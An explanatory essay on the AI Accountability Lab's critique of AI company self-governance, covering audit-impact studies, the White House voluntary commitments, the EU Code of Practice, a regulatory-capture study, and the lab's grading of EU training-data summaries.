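# The AI Accountability Lab's critique of how AI companies govern themselves

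## The lab and what it means by accountability

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) is a research group at Trinity College Dublin that studies the harm AI systems do and who, if anyone, has to answer for it. Its founder, Abeba Birhane, has led it since it opened on 28 November 2024. Several of its projects examine how AI companies govern themselves, which they do mostly by making promises, disclosing information and testing their own products. The lab argues that these activities do not make a company answerable for harm.

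Trinity College Dublin announced a starting grant for the lab of just under €1.5 million from three philanthropic funders: the AI Collaborative (an initiative of the Omidyar Group), Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation. The MacArthur Foundation has given $400,000 since 2024. The European AI & Society Fund added €199,978 in June 2025 for a project on auditing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, funded a study of training-data disclosure (ADAPT Centre, *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*, 2026). The lab is part of ADAPT, an Irish research centre. *Holding AI Accountable* (Vasylchenko, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute is funding research on AI companion apps and mental health. None of these funders is one of the large AI developers that the lab criticises.

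The AI Accountability Lab states its commitments openly. The first of its four aims is to "challenge and dismantle harmful technologies". The others are to inform policy with evidence, hold responsible bodies accountable and work towards just and equitable AI. The lab traces some of the most persistent problems in the field to "oppressive capitalist structures". Its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) makes not using generative AI the default in the staff's own research, citing environmental harm, labour exploitation and concentration of power. Members who want to use it must justify doing so, and they have more latitude for writing code than for producing ideas. Researchers with these commitments will probably look for failures more often than for successes. That doesn't make their findings wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how they collected and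 counted their data.

Birhane came to the subject by examining the data used to train AI systems, work she began about halfway through a doctorate in cognitive science at University College Dublin. An audit she wrote with Vinay Prabhu led to the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used image collection. She later audited the LAION datasets, large collections of images and captions from the web, before opening the lab.

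### Answerable to whom

Accountability here means being answerable to someone outside the company who can impose consequences or obtain a remedy. Nana Nwachukwu, a doctoral researcher at the lab, similarly told Vasylchenko that accountability depends on consequences when someone breaks an agreed procedure. Self-regulation lacks that outside party, because companies write, apply and check the rules themselves, and the rules have no legal force. A voluntary commitment is a company's public pledge that no authority can enforce.

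An audit also differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items that gives models comparable scores. An audit examines a specific AI system or dataset against a stated standard, and its purpose is to lead to action. A company can publish a poor benchmark score and do nothing further, but an audit has failed if no action follows, however good its measurements were.

A company can be fairly transparent without being accountable. For example, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its assessments for early-career and campus hiring. HireVue told the public about the result, though critics said it misrepresented ORCAA's analysis. But HireVue also set the scope of the audit and decided how much to act on it. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company announced changes, including an end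 to facial analysis, only after an advocacy group filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator. The pressure to change came from that complaint, which went to a body with legal powers.

### Which audits had consequences

That paper, subtitled *The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, sets out the standard that the lab applies in its own work. Birhane wrote it with Ryan Steed, Victor Ojewale, Briana Vecchione and Inioluwa Deborah Raji. It appeared in January 2024, ten months before the lab opened.

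Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment that compares a named target with stated expectations for the sake of accountability. To be independent, the auditors need only be separate from the team that built the system, so another unit of the same company can qualify. They call an auditor "internal" if it has a contract with the organisation it examines, as a hired consultancy does, and "external" if it has none.

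They collected 341 academic studies from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, partly by reading through proceedings and partly by keyword search. Outside academia, they selected example organisations and read their reports and websites. They defined impact as any change to the system, its owner or the surrounding institutions that followed directly from the audit, and drew the evidence from audit reports and news stories. They deliberately kept this definition broad, so press coverage of a neglected harm was enough to count.

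| Who audits | Whom the authors examined | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academics | 341 conference papers | Often unclear; some products improved and some datasets disappeared |
| Journalists | ProPublica, The Markup | Regulatory action, lawsuits and product changes, including a US settlement that stopped Facebook using an audience-selection tool for housing adverts |
| Civil society | Six groups, among them the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) | Court victories, including an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts in Idaho |
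| Law firms | Foxglove, AWO, Luminos.Law | Foxglove helped to end a UK exam-grading algorithm and a visa algorithm; the other two left little public trace |
| Government bodies | UK Information Commissioner's Office, US National Institute of Standards and Technology | The UK office fined TikTok £12.7 million over children's data; the US institute cannot enforce its guidance |
| Consultancies | ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI | Mostly unclear, apart from some influence by ORCAA on US policy |

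Birhane and colleagues found that academics, who write for publication, rarely attached demands to their findings, which is part of the reason so many academic audits had no visible effect. Among audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability". For audits of datasets, the figures were 39.1% and 9%. Many prominent papers also had co-authors at large technology companies, usually studying their own employers' systems, and affected people seldom took part. Consultancies and commercial law firms have a different problem, because they serve the client whose system they examine and often keep the results confidential.

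The audits that had consequences tended to name a particular company or product and say what should change. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software, is the standard academic example. It named the companies whose products performed worst on darker-skinned women, and the products later improved. Besides measuring, effective auditors found out from affected people what was going wrong, took the results to the press or to court, and often worked on behalf of those harmed. Some, like the UK Information Commissioner's Office, had legal powers. Birhane and colleagues think that the auditor's relationship with the people involved is one of the strongest influences on an audit's impact, and that better measurement alone is unlikely to achieve much.

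I would be a mistake to read the table as a league table, though.

The academic sample is close to a census of several conferences, but the other sample is a few organisations, some chosen because they were prominent. Nobody calculated a success rate for either newspaper investigations or conference papers, so a typical investigation may achieve no more than a typical paper. Academic work can also take years to have an effect, and the sample stops at 2022. The study is good evidence that specific demands and outside pressure help, but much weaker evidence for ranking the professions.

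The paper found that the type of auditor and the timing of the audit mattered less than the audit's goal, target, design and communication. It did not conclude that outsiders succeed and insiders fail. By this standard, a company's own test falls short when nothing obliges the company to act on the result, and so does an outsider's.

They also argue that auditing suits harms that someone can anticipate and measure, but works poorly for the chilling effect of surveillance or the concentration of corporate power (the lab has approached corporate power through a study of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry). A bad audit can also do damage. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) takes up their warning about "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to create an impression of accountability.

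### The stages that tools neglect

The same five researchers looked at the practical side in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which also predates the lab. They later presented it at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction. They held 27 interviews with 35 audit practitioners and catalogued 390 tools, counting checklists and statements of principle as well as software.

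They sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit: discovering harms, setting standards, getting access through channels the system's operator provides, collecting data independently, analysing performance, communicating results, and advocacy. Standard-setting had 184 tools, performance analysis 116, harms discovery 43, advocacy 13 and communication only 2. The counts in the paper vary slightly, and some tools evidently belong to more than one stage. The neglected stages are largely the ones that distinguished the effective audits in the earlier study.

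Counting tools is an imperfect way to judge need, because a campaign or a lawsuit may depend more on people and money than on specialised tools. In interviews, practitioners told Ojewale and colleagues that they struggled to involve affected people and to turn findings into consequences, and some named lack of funding as a barrier. The evidence reflects a Western perspective, since the researchers found interviewees through their own networks, 22 of the 27 interviews were in North America, and the searches were in English.

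### Can outsiders do the job?

Companies know their systems better than any outsider. They hold the training data, the model and the records of how people use it, and they employ the engineers who built it. An outside auditor may lack the access and expertise to reach a sound judgement.

Birhane and colleagues accept much of this. External auditors struggle to get information, and companies can dismiss their results or retaliate. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. But Birhane and colleagues argue that access doesn't determine whether an audit has any effect. Internal auditors may see everything and still fail to persuade their managers, and they face conflicts of interest and limits on what they can publish. Expertise also varies within every profession. The Markup's investigations, for example, were often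 more thorough and reproducible than some academic studies. Birhane and colleagues recommend that campaigners who lack statistical skills work with academics who lack contact with the public.

One journalist in the tools study told Ojewale and colleagues that "inside access can actually be a trap", because the company controls what the visitor sees. The journalist preferred to study a system's outputs, since those are what affect people's lives.

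That is a good answer for a discriminatory advert or a wrongly refused benefit, where the harm shows up in the output. It is less convincing for questions about a model's internals. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) gives the example of testing whether further training would undo a language model's safeguards, where it helps to have access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Training data is similarly difficult to audit, and outside auditors often have to study public datasets in place of the ones companies keep private. The objection therefore partly holds, and it supports the remedy that Birhane and her co-authors themselves favour, which is legal protection for external auditors and rules that give them access.

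### The justice-oriented framework

The lab's current project on auditing starts from a different weakness: a system can pass a technical test while doing the wrong job. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), written outside the lab, illustrates this with an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future costs instead of medical need. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses, those patients had to be sicker to receive the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only how accurately the algorithm predicted costs could have missed this disparity.

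The lab wants a framework for catching such cases by examining whose interests a system serves. According to the ADAPT Centre's *AI Accountability Lab Awarded €199,978 Grant to Advance Justice-Oriented AI Auditing* (2025), it will combine computational methods, theories of justice and existing regulation. A 2025 job advertisement from the lab, *Post Specification*, also mentions audits of agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy.

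The hard part is deciding what justice requires. Nwachukwu, whose research covers such frameworks, told Vasylchenko that the idea is "highly subjective" and that companies have too often defined it for themselves. She wants civil society, communities and users to define it instead. But those groups will disagree with one another, and an auditor still needs a standard definite enough to apply to a particular product. The Broken Bus study found that audits with unfocused aims had less effect, which is a practical reason to insist on such a standard.

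It is not yet clear how the lab will handle the problem. The AI Accountability Lab's *Our Work* page describes the framework in a single paragraph, and the recent publications listed there include neither the framework nor an audit that uses it. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for Proposals* (2024) requires grant holders to complete their funded activities by December 2026.

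## Voluntary promises, ethics claims and influence over the rules

The lab's objection to company promises, pieced together from its papers, has three steps. Companies pledge to behave well. They or their allies then cite the pledges as a reason to delay binding law or keep it light. When law comes anyway, the same companies help to shape it. If all three steps hold, an empty promise does more damage than it seems to, because it also weakens the rules that would have replaced it. The evidence for these steps is uneven, and it is thinnest for the second.

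### What binds a company that signs

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included having people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), guarding model weights against theft and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody created a way to monitor these pledges and that companies face no penalty for ignoring them. The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulation on the same issues came into force, so on paper the pledges were a stopgap rather than an argument against regulation.

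The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are voluntary too. EA Crux Project's *Voluntary Industry Commitments* puts the number of signatories at 16. The central commitment is for each company to write a document setting out how it will handle severe risks from its most advanced models.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice is a detailed manual for meeting some of the legal duties that the EU AI Act places on providers of general-purpose AI models. These are models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) explains that a company that follows the Code enjoys a "presumption of compliance" with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet its legal duties in its own way. Omissions from the Code are more serious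 than omissions from the White House pledges because a signatory can point to the Code as evidence that it has done what the law requires.

### The complaint about the Code

The lab criticises such an omission in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, where Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) write that the Code, drafted with industry participation, "was diluted at each stage" until human rights protections became optional. They make the point in a single clause, citing the article by Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris. Two of the three belonged to the working group of nearly 1,000 people that was drafting the Code, and Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer.

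Their article describes the penultimate draft, from March 2025, which required companies with the most powerful models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Risks to privacy and freedom of expression were on a second list, which had been renamed from "additional" to "optional". Discrimination had been moved there from the compulsory list. As an example, Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues write that if regulators classed R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as posing systemic risk, DeepSeek could have signed the Code and done nothing about bias or disinformation.

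The change would also have affected outside testing. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), civil society groups that took part in the drafting warned that independent assessors would examine only the risks the company itself had identified.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues think companies brought this about, and they report that a workshop participant spoke of the need to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. But the drafters also had a legal argument, which they could have held without any prompting from industry. They argued that the Act's "systemic" risks are those stemming from a model's most advanced capabilities, a reading that CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticises as too narrow.

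The lab also describes dilution "at each stage", but the article it cites documents only one demotion, between the second and third drafts. The article was written before the final Code, so the complaint is a fair criticism of the March draft but doesn't establish what the final Code requires. WITNESS, a human rights group, called the final version a significant step towards embedding fundamental rights in the governance of these models. It thought some changes answered civil society's demands, though it regretted that the Code remained voluntary.

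### How far companies kept the White House pledges

The lab has not scored any company's pledges. The best outside measurement is the study by Wang and colleagues, who turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 results, and the whole team settled the rest.

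The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13.3%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none got the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology.

These scores could be too low or too high. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, so a company may have scored zero for something it does but hasn't disclosed. That is especially likely for security, where publishing the details could help a thief. But companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual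 exploitation. Wang and colleagues also cannot tell which of these practices the companies would have adopted without any pledge.

So a score of 53.3% means that an outsider with access to everything the companies had published could confirm that they kept about half of their promises. They may have kept some of the others too. For the lab's purposes, an unconfirmed promise is nearly as damaging as a broken one, because nobody outside a company can hold it to a promise without knowing whether it kept it.

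### How the lab mapped influence over the rules

The third step of the argument is that companies shape the law. The lab examines this influence in its capture study, which it presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The study focuses on "Big AI", the lab's term for the few companies that build and mass-deploy large AI models. The term covers both newer developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and established companies, such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

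Seven experts met weekly for over ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. The team used these discussions and earlier research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying; private meetings with regulators; political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | The "revolving door" between public office and industry; officials who own a stake in companies they oversee |
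| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through industry consortia; recruiting small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws; retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Sponsoring events and research; hyping technology; ethics washing |

They then applied the list to 100 news articles in two sets. The first set had 25 articles, chosen at random from 100 that the researchers had shared among themselves in a private forum.

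For the second set, the researchers searched Google News for coverage of AI policy in the US, the EU and the UK during three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. These periods included the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the AI Act. The researchers removed duplicates from the 24,629 results and kept only articles from Reuters, which an earlier study of news quality had rated most reliable. They filtered the headlines for relevant words, which left 683 articles, then read those headlines and kept 181. From these they sampled 75, in proportion to the number in each period, and replaced any that were duplicates or didn't cover AI regulation.

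The researchers recorded 249 instances of capture mechanisms across the 100 articles, 79 in their own collection and 170 in the Reuters set. The most common category was attempts to shape knowledge and public debate, followed by elusion of law, which covered breaches and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained no mechanism.

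The researchers also found arguments justifying capture in 49 articles and grouped them into 11 narratives. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of all articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15%. Appeals to the national interest came third, often as warnings about falling behind in an AI race. Arguments about competitiveness came fourth, at 12%.

### Ethics washing and self-regulation

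"Ethics washing", one of the study's 27 mechanisms, applies when a company poses as a guardian of ethics, transparency or safety without meaningful action to back the claim, or while doing things that undermine it. "Self-regulation", one of the 11 narratives, is the view that AI needs rules, preferably non-binding pledges and codes of conduct led by industry.

The second label describes the middle step of the argument almost exactly, but it was among the rarer narratives. People quoted in these articles mostly argued that regulation was costly, excessive or bad for the country, and seldom that company pledges made it unnecessary. The pledges may still have made lawmaking somewhat less urgent, even if nobody said so in the articles. But the study doesn't show that, and the White House text suggests the opposite, because it says the pledges will remain in effect until regulation arrives.

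Ethics washing is also hard to identify from a news story. The annotator has to judge whether meaningful action followed a company's claim, and an article written on the day of an announcement seldom has enough evidence for that. The pledge scores would not be enough either, since Apple's 13.3% could result from ethics washing or equally from doing much of what it promised and publishing little.

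Event sponsorship is another of the mechanisms, and Birhane regards one of her own experiences as an example of where industry influence over events leads. In July 2025 she gave a keynote at AI for Good, a Geneva summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. In Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, she recounts that organisers asked her two hours beforehand to alter the talk or withdraw. She removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she also removed a slide linking Meta to illegal downloading of data. She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" above the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers told her she could not speak, then relented shortly before she went on stage.

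The ITU replied that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints". Coda Story, which published the reply, noted that the agency did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane counted 37 industry speakers among the 82 on the main stage, compared with five from academia and three from civil society. But she doesn't report that a sponsor asked for the changes, and several of the cuts concerned a war that a UN agency might have avoided mentioning for diplomatic reasons. The episode is reasonable evidence that the organisers wanted to avoid embarrassing named companies, but it doesn't show that the companies had any part in the cuts.

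### How much weight the counts can bear

Two members of the research team labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, overlapped on 44 and had nothing in common on 35. Exact agreement is difficult with 27 mechanisms to choose from and several possible per article, but complete disagreement on a third of the articles is harder to excuse, since the annotators shared a codebook and had discussed the definitions. They resolved the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. The final figures therefore depend on what the team that designed the categories could agree on, and another team might well arrive at different ones.

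The results also differ between the two sets of articles. Lobbying appears in 40% of the researchers' own collection and 3% of the Reuters set, and the revolving door appears in 24% and 5%, respectively. The researchers' collection was bound to have higher rates because they deliberately gathered articles about regulation and capture. It is useful for checking whether the categories fit known cases, but it is a poor guide to how common each category is. The total of 249 combines the two sets. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026) blurs the difference further by describing all 100 articles as published around the summits and the AI Act negotiations. The team used that criterion to select only the 75 Reuters articles.

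The low Reuters figure doesn't mean lobbying is rare. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that more than a quarter of US federal lobbyists were working on AI issues. Lobbyists mostly work out of sight, while news agencies report what people say and do in public. A count based on news will probably understate private influence and overstate public argument, which may partly explain why public argument ranked first.

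Elusion of law may be prominent for a similar reason. The researchers used "antitrust" as one of the words to select headlines, so their sample was likely to contain disputes over antitrust law. I am also wary of calling all of these disputes capture.

The study cites a definition under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt policies that the regulated companies favour. The annotators recorded conduct that might lead to that outcome, rather than the outcome itself. Breaking a privacy law, for example, does not by itself give a company influence over the regulator.

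Birhane and colleagues write that they do not seek to quantify the extent of capture, and that their results cannot show effects on regulation. Yet they also say that policymakers should treat the "extent and breadth" of capture as an emergency. Their study provides a useful list of things to look for and good evidence that reports of them are easy to find, but the claim of an emergency has to be supported by other work.

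For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how industry exerts influence. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 advocacy and 10 the capture of academic research. The experts worried that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but the experts were from outside the lab and identified many of the same channels. Wei and colleagues also caution that industry participation is an important part of making policy, which the lab's categories leave little room for.

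### When companies ask for law

Ball (2025) accepts that companies capture regulators but draws the opposite conclusion from the lab's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that a central AI regulator would invite capture, because regulators know less than the companies they oversee and tend to defer to them, even without corruption. Ball worries even more that other interest groups, such as doctors', lawyers' and teachers' organisations, could press a single regulator to hold back AI products that compete with their members.

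Ball proposes that governments license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. This is more than self-regulation, because the certifier is an outside party and the government oversees it. But people harmed by such misuse would lose a way to get compensation from the developer. The certifiers would also compete with one another, partly on cost, which could give them a reason to please the companies they certify. The Broken Bus study found that hired consultancies already face this problem.

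The lab's proposed remedies draw on experience with tobacco and other industries. Birhane and colleagues recommend binding rules for contact between government and industry, declarations of conflicts of interest, and more support for independent audits, investigative journalism and public campaigns.

Events in 2026 complicated both sides' accounts. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that in September the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. By early December Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits with evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Under his plan, the government could block training or release. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*,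 reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

Sacks means that safety rules can protect the companies that ask for them. The argument has some force because, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI shares the suspicion, even though he wants government to have authority over AI. He said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "regulation should never come from industry".

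Amodei has an answer to the charge that his company put off supporting legislation until it suited the company. He wrote in a June 2026 essay that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early legislation was likely to be ineffective. That is a reasonable argument about catastrophic risks, but it would not have justified waiting to legislate on discrimination or privacy, where the harms were already familiar.

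The lab's framework defines lobbying to include any communication meant to influence officials' decisions, so Amodei's approaches to government would count, whatever he asked for. The framework also directs attention to the details of a proposal. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for instance, proposes that governments and industry together develop the supply of independent evaluators by setting standards for them and making sure they have funding. Companies would thus help choose the standards for their own evaluators, which is the kind of arrangement that the lab's categories on rule-making and standard-setting are meant to identify.

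The framework can't distinguish a self-serving rule from a good one that a company happens to support. None of its 11 narratives covers companies asking for stricter law, and its articles stop in March 2025. It records who tried to influence the rules and how, so it would classify a company lobbying for outside testing much like one lobbying against it. Judging a rule requires reading the proposed law to see whom it binds, what it would cost smaller competitors and who could enforce it. If Congress gave a public authority the power to block a model's release, Anthropic would answer to an outside body that could impose consequences, even though the idea came from Anthropic.

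## What companies disclose about their training data

Outsiders need some idea of what is in a company's training data to hold the company to account for it. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write that copyright holders mostly can't check whether a company respected their wishes, privacy watchdogs mostly can't tell whether it used sensitive data, and researchers struggle to study what went into the model. Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit work at the lab, and Maximilian Gahntz leads AI policy at Mozilla, which funded the research.

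Companies used to disclose more. OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes this change to competition. Blankvoort and colleagues think companies also want to avoid legal liability.

Between 2021 and 2023, before the lab existed, Birhane and several co-authors examined the image dataset LAION-400M and then compared it with the much larger LAION-2B. They found pornography, racist slurs and hateful captions, and hateful text was more common in the larger set. They could do this because LAION, a non-profit, had published its data. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google could have run the same search on the data behind those companies' closed models, which might have been better or worse. LAION therefore took criticism that its closed competitors escaped, and other developers could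 reasonably have concluded that publishing data invites criticism. Legally requiring all developers to disclose their training data weakens the incentive to withhold it, but only if the disclosures must be detailed enough to expose problems in the closed companies' data too.

### The EU rule

Blankvoort and colleagues regard Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act as the best chance for now of seeing what goes into the leading models. It obliges every company or group that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the training content, even if the model is free and open-source. Providers must fill in a template, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes its three parts:

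- **General information:** the provider, the model, the types of content (such as text or video) and the amount of each, within broad ranges.
- **Data sources:** public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from the web, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, providers must name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
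- **Data processing:** what the provider did to respect copyright holders' opt-outs and to remove illegal content.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, could not act on breaches until 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Without enforcement in the first year, the duty was in practice close to a voluntary commitment.

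One complaint in Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* is that the Commission settled for broad ranges in the template, where the think tank had proposed exact figures for the size and make-up of datasets. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that companies could not tell whether the top 10% in the domain list should be taken separately for each type of content or across all of it.

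### How the lab grades a summary

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out the lab's scoring method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, a paper for the FAccT conference. They turned the template into 242 questions in eight sections. Seven sections follow the template, and the eighth covers the document itself. Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness grade, which measures whether people could act on the information.

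An evaluator gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and multiplies it by a weight between 1 and 25 that reflects how much the researchers think the information matters. They leave out questions that don't apply to the model. The score for each grade is then:

score (%) = 100 × (sum of mark × weight) ÷ (sum of the weights of all applicable questions)

According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, a score of at least 95 earns an A+, 90 an A, 80 a B+, 75 a B, 60 a C+, 50 a C, 40 a D+ and 25 a D. Anything lower is an F. The paper describes averaging the section scores instead of adding up points, but its published results don't match. A plain average would have given Apertus, a Swiss model, about 95.2% for transparency and an A+, but the paper gives it 92.9% and an A.

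Three parts of the summary matter most to an author who wants to know whether a company crawled her website and how to keep it out in future. The first is the domain list, with four questions worth 25 points each: whether the company provides the list, and whether it is accurate, easy to reach and readable. The second is the crawler names, with five questions worth 15 points each. With a crawler's name, she can search for it in her server's logs and block it through robots.txt, a file in which website owners specify what crawlers should not access. The third is the company's account of how it handles opt-outs, with five questions worth 18 points each.

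A company that leaves out the domain list loses 100 points, 50 of them from usefulness. The usefulness questions on crawling are worth 103 points, so the company can score at most 53, or 51.46%. Bielik, a Polish model, scored exactly that in January 2026, which suggests that the missing list accounted for all the usefulness points it lost on crawling.

Even a perfect summary might not show the author whether a company used her pages. A small website is unlikely to be among the top 10% of domains, so she could learn almost nothing from its absence from the list. She would have to check her own logs for the crawler's name, if she had kept them. The company may also have got her pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In that case, she would need to know which version of the archive it used so that she could look for her pages there.

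### What the grades leave out

The evaluators assume a company's answers are correct unless something in the summary contradicts them, so a false summary could earn a high grade if it were complete, readable and consistent. The evaluators say they will revise the scores if errors are found, but finding an error usually takes a whistleblower, a lawsuit or access to the data.

Companies also earn points under the framework for disclosing more than the law requires. Blankvoort and colleagues scored the template's optional fields as if they were mandatory, to encourage fuller disclosure. In the section on crawling, the optional comments carry up to 100 points, as many as the compulsory domain list. Some of those points are for listing more domains than the template requires, or the web addresses of individual works. A company could therefore comply fully and still lose many points, so a poor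 grade does not necessarily mean a breach of the Act. The grades are the researchers' judgement and have no legal effect.

The paper cautiously calls poor summaries "potentially in breach". The lab's blog post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) is less careful and accuses most providers of "trying to box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". The scores can show that an answer is vague, but not why the company wrote it that way.

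In the January assessment, one researcher scored each summary and a second then checked the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the second researcher did not score the summaries independently. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the framework with copyright holders, privacy authorities or AI companies. The usefulness grade is therefore the researchers' own estimate of what an author could do with a summary.

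### From five summaries to eighty

In January 2026 the researchers first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements, while Mistral did not reply. The researchers then searched more widely and found four summaries, for Apertus, Bielik, HuggingFace's SmolLM3 and the image model Bria 3.2. They also graded a file that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model, because it resembled the template.

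By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 more were missing. On 2 December, the lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 as found and 46 as missing. The share found was about 66% in August and 63% in December. Google accounted for 14 of the summaries missing in December, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four.

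In August the lab said it intended to start treating variants such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as separate models that need their own summaries, and both Sol and another variant, Terra, are on the December list of missing summaries. That change alone could have lengthened the list, so the increase doesn't show that compliance slipped.

The two halves of the calculation also measure different things, so neither percentage is a compliance rate. The lab counts the summaries it finds by document and the missing ones by model, although one document can cover several models. The 80 documents it found include summaries for old Microsoft models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023, that are not due until August 2027, but the August list of missing summaries left out models with that later deadline.

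More importantly, all six companies that had published nothing in January now have at least one graded summary. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. Enforcement began during this period and is the obvious explanation, though the companies also had more time to prepare.

The quality varied widely among the 64 summaries that the lab had graded by December:

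| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

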